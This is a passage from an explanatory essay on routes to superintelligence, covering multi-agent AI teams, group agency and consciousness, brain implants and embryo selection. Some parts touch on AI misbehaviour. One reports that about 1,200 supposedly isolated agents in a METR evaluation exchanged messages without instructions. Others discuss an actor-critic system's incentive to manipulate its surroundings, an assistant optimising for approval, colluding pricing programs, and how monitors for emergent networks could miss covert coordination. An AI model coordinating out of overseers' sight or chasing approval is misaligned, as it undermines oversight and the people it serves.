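The researchers tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They gave teams and single agents the same tools and matched their computing budgets. The table shows the average percentage of tasks each completed, or the nearest equivalent score.

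| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Finding information online | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
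| Planning in a game | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Teams helped most with financial analysis, where the best design raised the score by 80.8 per cent. One agent could read the news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these tasks in turn and often lacked the time to search widely enough.

The planning tasks involved making objects in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last. A single agent could look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone into place and make the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check supplies that everyone could already see. All of the teams did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on these tasks.

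Averaged across all tasks and designs, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. That average is a poor guide to any particular task, but it is evidence against the idea that more agents are generally better.

A central orchestrator mattered less for financial analysis than one might expect. Decentralised teams scored 61 per cent, almost as high as centralised ones, and even independent agents scored 55. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from looking in several places at once, which is mildly encouraging for networks that have no centre.

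Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the results. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For example, across the four sets of tasks other than software and command-line work, a single agent failed 53 per cent of the time and independent agents 63 per cent.

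Communication took a lot of computing. Independent teams used 58 per cent more tokens than a single agent, centralised teams 285 per cent more and hybrid teams 515 per cent more. Singer and Garzino Demo expected AI teams to avoid most of the drawbacks of human teamwork, since models don't have personal conflicts, and thought the remaining computing overhead would often be negligible. These results suggest they were too optimistic, at least for teams that exchange a lot of messages.

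Adding agents also tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Teams should therefore become less useful for any given set of tasks as models improve. But people will presumably give better models harder tasks, and teams may help with those.

These results may not apply directly to a very large network, because the teams had at most four members and worked within a fixed computing budget, so each agent got less computing when others joined. In Digital Gaia, a new member would normally bring its own processor, but the extra computing would not remove the need to do the steps of a plan in order.

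### A million agents on one small server

*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) created far more agents, 1,052,065 in total, and kept them on a server with a four-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. The project takes its name from Kevin Kelly's word for the combined intelligence of humans, machines and nature.

This was possible because almost none of the agents were running. Each was a stored description of about 739 bytes, such as one for a privacy-focused senior analyst who produces financial charts. When a task arrived, an orchestrator divided it into steps and looked for suitable agents. The system then gave the chosen description and a set of tools to a language model. The server could route about 10 requests per second, so giving every agent one task would have taken around 30 hours.

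Nie and colleagues hid one agent with a rare skill among others, then gave the orchestrator a task that needed that skill. The search took about 70 seconds in populations of 100 to 100,000 agents, but over 180 seconds in a population of a million, because so many other agents had similar descriptions. This suggests that even a very good specialist is of limited use in a large network unless other members can find it.

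The researchers also gave Holos 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and deliberately made some of the agents fail. Holos succeeded on 35 to 39 per cent of the questions, whatever the failure rate. When every agent chosen first failed, replacements kept the success rate at about 37 per cent, but each task took about six attempts on average.

This is evidence of resilience, as Nie and colleagues say, but it also suggests that the agents weren't very specialised, since losing the first choice for every job made almost no difference. Many of them were the same models with different descriptions. The experiment also doesn't show that having a million agents helped, because Nie and colleagues don't compare the result with what a single agent using the same models would achieve.

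In a simulated market, agents gained or lost credit according to their results, and those with more credit got more work. Reliable agents ended up with 87.5 per cent of the tasks and malicious ones with 2.9 per cent. This is a promising way to find good agents, but the tasks were artificial and the researchers set each agent's ability in advance. In a real market, it might take years to judge the quality of some work.

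Agents can start cooperating without an orchestrator or a market. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a July evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although nobody had asked them to coordinate.

### What makes human groups intelligent

Psychologists have studied whether some groups of people are generally more intelligent than others. Individuals who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which is the main evidence for general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Williams Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported in *Science* that the same is true of groups. Their 699 participants worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements.

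A single factor, which Woolley and her colleagues called collective intelligence, explained over 40 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores. It also predicted how well the groups did at a more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer. It was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly.

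Others have disputed both the factor and its causes. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies in which individual IQ explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and found no significant benefit from equal turn-taking. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak, and thought a few groups making little effort on every task could produce much of the pattern.

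In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. How a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skills did. Woolley and one of her 2010 co-authors worked on the meta-analysis, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, but it covers many more groups than Bates and Gupta's studies.

If Riedl and colleagues are right, better organisation can make the same people more intelligent as a group. This supports the patchwork idea that a new way of dividing work could greatly improve a network without improving its members. But the studies compare groups with other groups, so they don't show that a well-organised group of average people can do what an exceptional person can.

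It's also unclear how far the results apply to AI. Genewein and colleagues think that human groups benefit mainly from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. Copies of one language model can work in parallel, but it's still an open question whether giving them different instructions makes them different enough to benefit from specialisation.

### When numbers can replace ability

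Adding agents helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, because the group then needs only one success, not a majority. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a proof, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one, and 500 have a more than 99 per cent chance. A proof checker can then reject the failures.

But more attempts can't help if the chance of success is zero. Four of the models tested on unsolved Erdős problems found no proofs, and a thousand more attempts by each might or might not have found one. Nobody can tell from a few failures whether a problem is very hard for a model or completely beyond it, and copies of the same model are likely to be stuck for the same reason.

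Having many machines can also make up for the limited ability of each one when the work divides into separate pieces, as in searching company filings or listening for chainsaws. Combining their estimates can improve accuracy if the machines are better than chance and make different mistakes. Adding machines helps much less with a long plan in which each step depends on the last, or with a judgement that nobody can check and that every machine has learned to make in the same way.

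The river basin needs both kinds of work. More devices would help count the timber lorries, but suspecting the felled trees in the first place requires connecting separate clues. A million agents that each understand one clue won't necessarily make that connection. One of them has to bring the clues together and see why they matter, or the network needs some other way to do so.

An ensemble could therefore become superhuman at searching and monitoring long before it met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The DeepMind standard is even harder to meet, because groups of experts already divide their work. AI agents would have to organise themselves much better than people do or be much more capable individually. So far there is more evidence for the second possibility. In Kim and colleagues' tests, more capable models tended to do better in every kind of team, while adding agents made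 almost no difference on average.

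## When an ensemble counts as one mind

Even an ensemble that outperformed every group of human experts would not necessarily be one mind. In 2008 Vinge, as quoted by Gizmodo, described a successful network as "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being", which could mean at least three things. The network might only get superhuman results, such as controlling floods better than any water authority. It might be a single agent, with aims that explain what it does. Or it might be a conscious subject that has experiences, as a person does.

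Superhuman ability, aims and consciousness don't have to occur together. A stock market combines more information than any trader has, but it has no aims. A small family firm can have aims without being superhuman at anything, and a rabbit is probably conscious but can't do mathematics. "Wake up", which Vinge had used in 1993, suggests consciousness, while "effective" suggests results. Neither term settles whether the network would have aims, which probably matters most to the people who have to live with it.

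### How a group can have views of its own

*What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) summarises the general account of group agents that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On this account, an agent has beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its desires in the light of its beliefs. Only the way these states function matters, so a robot or a company can qualify. A thermostat arguably qualifies too, but List thinks there is little point in calling it an agent, because a simple mechanism explains everything it does.

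Shoppers who happen to be in the same supermarket are not a group agent, because nothing combines their beliefs and desires. Neither are two people who carry a piano downstairs together, since their individual intentions are enough to explain what happens. But economists successfully predict how firms behave by treating each firm as having aims, and List takes this as a reason to accept, at least provisionally, that group agents exist.

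Combining beliefs is harder than it sounds. Suppose three engineers on a town's flood committee agree that the town will flood if and only if heavy rain falls on saturated soil. They vote by majority on whether heavy rain will fall, whether the soil is saturated, and whether the town will flood.

| | Heavy rain tonight? | Soil saturated? | Will the town flood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
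| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee of engineers can hold inconsistent views even when each engineer's views are consistent. It might expect heavy rain on saturated soil, which would flood the town, and also expect the town to stay dry. This is called the discursive dilemma, and it makes the committee a poor agent. A hospital that asked about the rain and the soil would move its patients, while a school that asked about flooding would stay open.

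List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on logically connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives every member equal weight, and decides each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

The committee therefore has to give something up. It could vote on the rain and the soil and deduce that the town will flood, although two of its three members disagree. It could vote only on the flood, but then it would have no agreed reasons for its answer and no guidance if the rain stopped early. Or it could let one engineer decide everything.

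Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes a more extreme example from Pettit. Three employees are deciding whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable, and each thinks a different one of these conditions is not met. A majority therefore thinks each condition is met, so if the group decides by voting on the conditions separately, it will accept a sacrifice that all three members oppose.

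According to *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Pettit thinks certain groups face overwhelming pressure to be consistent as a group, even if the group's views then differ from those of its members. A committee that has announced heavy rain on Monday and saturated soil on Tuesday can't vote freely about the flood on Wednesday if it wants anyone to rely on it. So a group needs some organisation to act as one agent, and networked devices would too. Three gauges voting by radio could produce the same contradiction, and the pumps might act on one half of it while the reservoir gate acted on the other.

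### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a mathematical test based on behaviour. Roughly, a group is an agent if one can predict what it does by treating it as a single rational agent with a goal. The predictions must also hold when someone changes the group's circumstances.

The test compares two models of the same system. The detailed model contains all the members. The simple one replaces them with a single agent that always chooses what scores highest on its utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. A translation called τ turns a state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and a second, ω, does the same for changes, such as a tax on some of the members.

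For any change y that ω covers, one can either apply y to the detailed model and translate the outcome with τ, or apply the translated change ω(y) to the simple model. If both methods always give the same probabilities, the simple model is a valid abstraction, and the group counts as an agent with that utility function.

A rock would pass this test, because any behaviour is the best choice for an agent indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would change its policy in response to some change in how its surroundings work. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group whose members all have fixed policies can't be a non-trivial agent. A thermostat's policy is fixed in this sense. It responds to the temperature, but if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the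 room got cold.

A group can also have an aim that none of its parts has. In a common design for learning systems, a part called the actor chooses actions, and a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues show that treating the pair as a single agent that maximises the real reward is a valid abstraction. This explains why the pair has an incentive to manipulate its surroundings, even though neither part appears to have one when analysed separately.

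They also tested how far countries behave as agents, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizens gained from some pollution at home but were harmed by the world total, and each country voted on its own level. The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared this with a baseline prediction that the levels would not change.

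When countries used median voting, predictions that treated them as agents had errors 88.6 per cent smaller than predictions that assumed no change. The errors were 95 per cent smaller under a system that charges voters for the costs they impose on others, which gives them a reason to be honest. When each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, the errors were 9.3 per cent larger than if no change was assumed.

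These results support List and Pettit's view that organisation turns a group into an agent, and suggest that agency can be a matter of degree. The random method's failure isn't surprising, because a lottery's results can't be predicted from any fixed set of aims. The simulation was also only a proof of concept. Its citizens were perfectly rational, their preferences had a convenient mathematical form, and it included no AI agents.

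### Whether the whole could be conscious

A group could pass all these tests without feeling anything. List distinguishes awareness, which includes taking in information, paying attention to it and reporting it, from experience, such as how pain feels. He thinks groups can literally be aware of things, as the FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence. His own university also sleeps in a sense, since it closes for the holidays and responds only to emergencies. It is much harder to establish whether groups can have experiences.

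Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should probably accept that an ensemble can be conscious. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most would say the same about rabbits, and about aliens who talked and wrote philosophy as people do, whatever their bodies were like. Schwitzgebel imagines squid-like aliens that think with a thousand detachable limbs connected by light signals, and mammoth-like aliens with ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. If these aliens could be conscious, a conscious being can have parts that are physically separate, and those parts can be animals.

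The United States seems to qualify by the same standards. A human brain has about 10^14 connections between neurons. The country has about 300 million people, and an eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one in 300 of those cells is carrying information from other people, the country also has about 10^14 connections between people. It pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for example through the census. Schwitzgebel thinks it does so with at least as much sophistication as a rabbit.

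Tononi's integrated information theory implies the opposite. Under the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a single whole. When one such system contains another, as a country contains brains, the theory's exclusion rule allows consciousness only at the most integrated level. If a brain is more integrated than a country, only the citizens are conscious. List uses the theory to argue that group agents probably have no experiences, but he calls the argument tentative because the theory is still controversial.

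The exclusion rule also has strange consequences. Schwitzgebel imagines an election with so many ballot measures that the electorate becomes almost as integrated as a voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make every voter lose consciousness, though they would all go on talking and behaving as before. The rule may not exclude all groups. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a reply to List, argues that a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious, though its consciousness would probably differ greatly from that of its members.

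One of several objections to Schwitzgebel's view comes from Andy Clark, who has argued that consciousness depends on fast, closely synchronised activity of a kind that occurs inside brains. A country has no such activity, and a planet-wide network wouldn't either. Schwitzgebel replies that intelligent aliens could be the size of a planet, with delays of hours between their parts, and that nobody would have a good reason to deny them consciousness.

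In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) defends the principle that a group is not conscious if its conscious members are related to the whole in a particular way. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle seems ad hoc and might not even exclude existing groups.

Chalmers suggested another objection, without endorsing it. The country's intelligence might come almost entirely from its people rather than from the connections between them. A creature steered by two little people talking inside its head would be intelligent for the same reason, and it seems odd to count it as a third conscious being. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, and that much of a brain's work also happens within its subsystems.

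This objection still seems the most promising, because when a country works something out, some person in it has usually worked it out. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has shown that the country is conscious or only challenged materialists to explain why it isn't. His argument works better as a challenge, since nobody knows whether exchanging information and pursuing goals are what make a rabbit conscious.

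### A river basin, a data centre and a mayor

The devices in the river basin get good results, though only with water. They also represent the river, have a target for the flow through the town and can move a gate, so they are an agent in the minimal sense that a thermostat is. They would probably fail the causal test for a non-trivial agent if their policies were fixed, but they might pass it if they found a new way to protect the town after a landslide blocked a channel. Ownership also matters, because if the farmers' devices protect fields and the town's devices protect streets, there may be no single aim that predicts what they all do when the reservoir is full.

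The exclusion rule is less of an obstacle for these devices than for a country, because the individual devices presumably aren't conscious. But integrated information theory measures a system's integration at its weakest point, where cutting it in two would make the least difference. A network connected by slow radios could be cut in many places with little effect, so it would score very low.

Many copies of one model in a data centre can be separate agents, even though their identical parameters might make them seem more like one mind. Tomašev and colleagues think that using copies can reduce conflicts of aims within a collective. But if one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they are two agents with opposite aims. The copies would be much closer to a single agent if a company gave them all one goal and a way to settle disagreements. A shared goal alone would not be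 enough, because copies that had read different documents could still produce the same contradiction as the flood committee.

Exchanging messages isn't enough to make the copies one agent. METR's report of about 1,200 agents that coordinated without instructions doesn't by itself show that they were a single agent. Stronger evidence would be the agents reorganising themselves to reach a goal another way after someone blocked their route.

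Theories of consciousness also disagree about the data centre. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a central exchange that collects information from specialised parts and makes it available to all of them. Software could provide such an exchange, and List accepts that a group could have one too, though he doubts that the theory explains experience. Tononi and Koch argue that ordinary digital computers would have hardly any consciousness, whatever programs they ran.

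The mayor with an AI assistant is already a conscious agent. In Brin's picture, she supplies the desires, and she and the assistant act as one agent as long as her aims predict what they do together. The actor and critic suggest how this could fail. Suppose the assistant proposes whatever she is most likely to approve. The two of them will pursue what she wants if she judges its proposals accurately, but if she judges them badly, they will pursue her approval instead, and her aims will predict their actions poorly.

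Under the exclusion rule, a typed conversation between the mayor and the assistant wouldn't create a second conscious subject, because the mayor's brain is far more integrated than the pair. A brain implant with enough bandwidth might change that. The rule would then imply that her stream of experience ended when the pair's began. That would be either a serious reason to be wary of implants or another reason to doubt the rule.

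### How anyone would recognise a patchwork AGI

A patchwork AGI might emerge without anyone noticing, since there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough different areas to count as generally intelligent. They propose monitoring:

- how complex the tasks are that the most capable teams of agents can complete;
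- how often new collaborations lead to new kinds of ability;
- whether stable groups of agents with high-bandwidth connections form within the network, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores".

They add that the change may be gradual, so monitors should follow trends as well as set thresholds.

These are signs of collective intelligence, which Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish from collective agency. A market of research agents could show all of them without having any aims as a whole. A few dozen pricing programs that together kept rents high might show none of them, because setting a rent is an easy task. Comparing the network with its members can also mislead, because if every agent improved until it could do the work alone, the sign would disappear even though the network had become more capable.

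Monitoring connections would miss agents that coordinate without messages. Ants and Wikipedia editors coordinate through the traces they leave, and identical copies of a model may make the same choice without any contact. A Digital Gaia of slow radios might never form a high-bandwidth core. In a network that spans many companies, nobody may have access to enough records to see the pattern.

The causal test might detect some of these cases. If a regulator banned one of the pricing programs and the others adjusted so that rents stayed the same, that would be some evidence of a shared aim, but a housing shortage could have the same effect. To tell the two apart, the regulator would have to try several changes, which is easy in a simulation but much harder in a real city, where the changes could affect what people pay in rent.

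## How far human intelligence has been and could be amplified

An amplified human already has a single mind, so the question of whether one is present doesn't arise. It is less certain how far anyone can extend that mind. To produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, implants, genetics or AI assistance would have to take a person far beyond everyone else in virtually every domain. Most of the gains that researchers have measured so far, or estimated for the future, are small.

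### Ten bits per second

Musk wants a faster connection to the brain because he thinks speech and typing hold people back. Whether they do depends on whether people can think of what to say faster than they can speak or type it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to choose one option from 1,024.

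The two Caltech neuroscientists measure a behaviour by working out how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, rather than the five or six it would carry if the dozens of keys on a keyboard were equally likely, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Expert typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random characters.

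Slow fingers don't seem to explain the low rate. In one kind of competition, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a recent record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, which works out at 11.8 bits per second. He then took about 7 seconds to solve it. If his hands had been the limiting factor, studying the cube should have taken a much smaller share of the time. Memory champions reach similar rates, from about 5 bits per second for strings of binary digits to 18 for the order of a pack of cards.

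"About 10" is a loose description of these figures. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. Some of the spread depends on what is being measured. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing speech with animal communication, cites estimates of 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. But even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with the 1.6 billion that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough.

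Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which matter most for intelligence.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates how much information human movement carries in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He takes 14 groups of joints, gives each 10 possible positions, and records them 10 times a second, so describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This figure overstates the information in real movement because it treats every position as equally likely, whereas a walker's knee is usually close to where one would expect it to be a tenth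 of a second later.

Angle is more convincing on two other points. Even if people make decisions at a low rate, a device may need to be precise to read them, just as a camera needs a sharp picture to capture a number plate of a few characters. People also want more from their senses than the information a task requires, so someone who has lost her sight may not be satisfied with a voice that tells her who is in the room.

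Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why extra electrodes might bring diminishing gains. An implant records signals, a computer decodes some of them, and the user then has to confirm which of the decoded states she meant. The decoder might detect a word she considered and rejected, or one she was only reading. Better recording would reveal more of these candidates, but it wouldn't make her choose faster. Software that predicts her words could reduce the number of choices. Jiang also notes that all existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so plans might still form faster in the brain than anyone can express them.

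Even if they don't, the rate is a poor measure of how good the thinking is. Suppose a mathematician spends a year on a proof that fills 20 pages of 3,000 characters each. At one bit per character, the proof contains 60,000 bits, which she could type in 100 minutes at 10 bits per second. An infinitely fast connection to her computer would have saved her less than two hours of that year.

### What implants can do now

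The best evidence on long-term use of an implant comes from T15, a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has also made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his nearly two years with the implant. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he intends, and a language model turns the sounds into likely words.

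T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. By his own strict ratings, the software got 53 per cent of his sentences exactly right the first time. He corrected another 13 per cent and marked 26 per cent as mostly correct.

The system's accuracy of over 99 per cent comes from tests in which T15 repeated sentences from a screen. In one set of tests, he reached that accuracy at about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud. When he only mouthed the words, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. Most of his daily use was also faster than 31 words a minute and less than 99 per cent accurate.

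| Person and task | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 24% of words |
| Earlier speech implant with a talking avatar | 78 | 25% of words |
| T15, repeating sentences aloud | 31 | Under 1% of words |
| T15, repeating sentences silently | 50 | 3.5% of words |
| T15, daily use | 56 | 8% of sentences not even mostly correct |
| T18, typing with imagined finger movements | 22 | About 10% of characters |
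| Healthy speaker giving a presentation | 160 | – |

*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, reports the first two results. Both systems were faster than T15's, but they got about a quarter of the words wrong. Recent progress has been mainly in accuracy and in letting people use the devices without a researcher in the house. T15's 56 words a minute is slightly faster than the average typist's 51 and about a third of the speed of ordinary speech. By Zheng and Meister's method, it is just under 5 bits per second.

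T18, a man with a spinal cord injury, types through a brain implant by trying to move his fingers. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, report that his speed rose with practice from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy hardly changed, so most of the improvement seems to have come from T18 himself. Implant users therefore still have to learn, at the pace of a person learning to type.

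T15 can also move a cursor, at 2.9 bits per second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, while those using the Brainfingers headband, which needs no surgery, stayed below 0.5. The tasks differed, so the comparison with T15 is rough, but it is consistent with Angle's point that even slow output needs detailed recording.

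All of these devices restore a lost ability, but none has yet restored it fully, and the same is true of retinal implants. Zheng and Meister thought these implants had failed altogether because the patients remained legally blind. In a later trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, 26 of 32 people with macular degeneration could read substantially more letters on an eye chart after a year with PRIMA, a chip under the retina. This was a large benefit to them, but their sight was still far below normal.

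The nearest thing to enhancement is probably an experiment that Robert Hampson and colleagues reported in 2018. They stimulated the hippocampus, which is important for memory, in patients with epilepsy, using patterns based on its own activity when the patients remembered well. The patients' memory for pictures improved by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have partly repaired a deficit. Nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person better than other healthy people at reasoning, in one domain or in many.

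Loading a skill directly into the brain looks harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else. The pattern would have to fit the second person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which all differ from the pianist's. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still need to practise.

### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods could in principle change the quality of thinking, which a faster connection does not. Embryo selection is the only such method already on sale. Clinics read thousands of DNA variants from a few cells of each embryo, then rank a couple's embryos by polygenic score, which is the sum of the variants' small estimated effects.

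A short formula gives the expected gain from choosing the top-ranked embryo instead of an average one from the same parents:

**expected gain = M(n) × 15 × √(r² / 2)**

M(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying by 15 converts the result into IQ points, because IQ has a standard deviation of 15. The predictor's accuracy, r², is the share of the variance in IQ between people that the score explains. The formula halves it because the variance of scores among siblings is about half that among unrelated people.

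With 10 embryos, M is 1.54. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variance, half of that is 0.05, and its square root is 0.224. Multiplying 1.54 by 15 and by 0.224 gives 5.2 points.

| Embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 16% | Score explains 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
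| 1,000 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only roughly doubles the gain, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A better predictor helps more, though r² must quadruple to double the gain.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2014 paper on embryo selection for cognitive enhancement gave figures that match the last column. They assumed that geneticists would eventually be able to predict about half the variance. Five years later, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selection with the predictors available at the time would add only about 2.5 IQ points. The formula gives the same result for five embryos and a score that explains 4 per cent of the variance. Karavani's team also looked at height in large families and found that in most of them the child with the top score was not the tallest.

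Predictors have improved since. James Lee and colleagues reported in 2018 that their best polygenic scores explained 7 to 10 per cent of the variance in cognitive performance. Herasight, which sells embryo screening and so has an interest in a high figure, claimed about 16 per cent in 2025. That would make the gain from choosing the best of 10 embryos 6.5 IQ points.

Actual gains would usually be smaller. Many couples don't get 10 healthy embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. The scores are less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, because most people in the original studies had European ancestors. They also pick up some effects of family background, which siblings share. Scores for years of education, for example, predict differences between siblings only about half as strongly as differences between strangers. And since siblings often differ by 10 points or more,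 the child from the top-scoring embryo could easily do worse than a child from another embryo would have.

Average IQ scores have already risen by more than this without embryo selection. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found a rise of roughly 30 points in about a century. Better schooling, nutrition and health probably explain much of it. The scores may overstate the gain in intelligence, since people have also become more used to the kind of abstract puzzles in the tests. The rise did not produce anyone whose intelligence was superhuman in the sense that matters here.

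A 5-point IQ gain would matter more to a society than to any one family. If a whole generation gained 5 points, the share of people above 145 on the old scale would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. There would be nearly three times as many exceptionally able people, and they would be much like those alive today.

### Repeated selection and editing

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection many times before any child is born. Scientists would choose the best embryo, turn some of its cells into eggs and sperm, combine them with those from other chosen embryos, and select again. Each round might take months instead of a human generation. They estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in 10 might raise IQ by as much as 65 points, and ten rounds by as much as 130.

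This is the only biological method with projections that look clearly superhuman, but it depends on a step that has so far worked only in animals. Researchers have produced healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells. Growing cells for many rounds could also introduce new genetic errors.

It isn't clear what a gain of 130 points would mean either. IQ describes where someone stands among other people, and nobody is nearly nine standard deviations above average. The projection assumes that the variants' effects continue to add up far outside the range in which geneticists measured them. Animal breeding suggests that they can add up to very large changes. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breed beside chickens from a 2005 one, and the modern birds grew more than four times as heavy by the same age. But intense selection for growth has given chickens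 leg and heart problems, and an unusual brain might have unexpected problems too.

With editing, parents wouldn't depend on the embryos they happened to get, but a large gain would need many changes. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, and each could miss its target or damage the DNA nearby. Editing also requires knowing which variant has the effect, whereas a selection score can use a variant close to it, since parents usually pass on both together. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the births of the first children from edited embryos. The children had changes to a single gene, and even those were not the changes he had intended.

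Even with repeated selection or editing, the children would take about 25 years to grow up. Selection over several generations of actual people would take a century or more.

Critics of selection also object on ethical grounds:

- Wealthy parents would use it first, which could turn a difference in money into a difference in ability that their children inherit.
- Choosing against lower scores may express the view that some people's lives are worth less, and it recalls the forced sterilisations of the eugenics movement.
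- A child can't consent, and parents who paid for intelligence might expect too much of it.
- A variant that raises a score for education may also raise the risk of a disorder.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu defends selection, arguing that parents have good reason to choose the child who is likely to have the best life, just as they choose a good school. The comparison with schools is fairly strong for a gain of 5 points, because parents already buy advantages of about that size. It is weaker for repeated selection, which would create people unlike anyone who has ever lived and couldn't be tested without creating some of them first. Public funding could meet the objection about money, but a 25-year delay would still leave a generation in which some countries had adopted the method and others hadn't.

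### People working with AI

Adults can use AI assistance without surgery, and researchers have tested it in hundreds of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 of the earlier ones, mostly with AI systems older than today's language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

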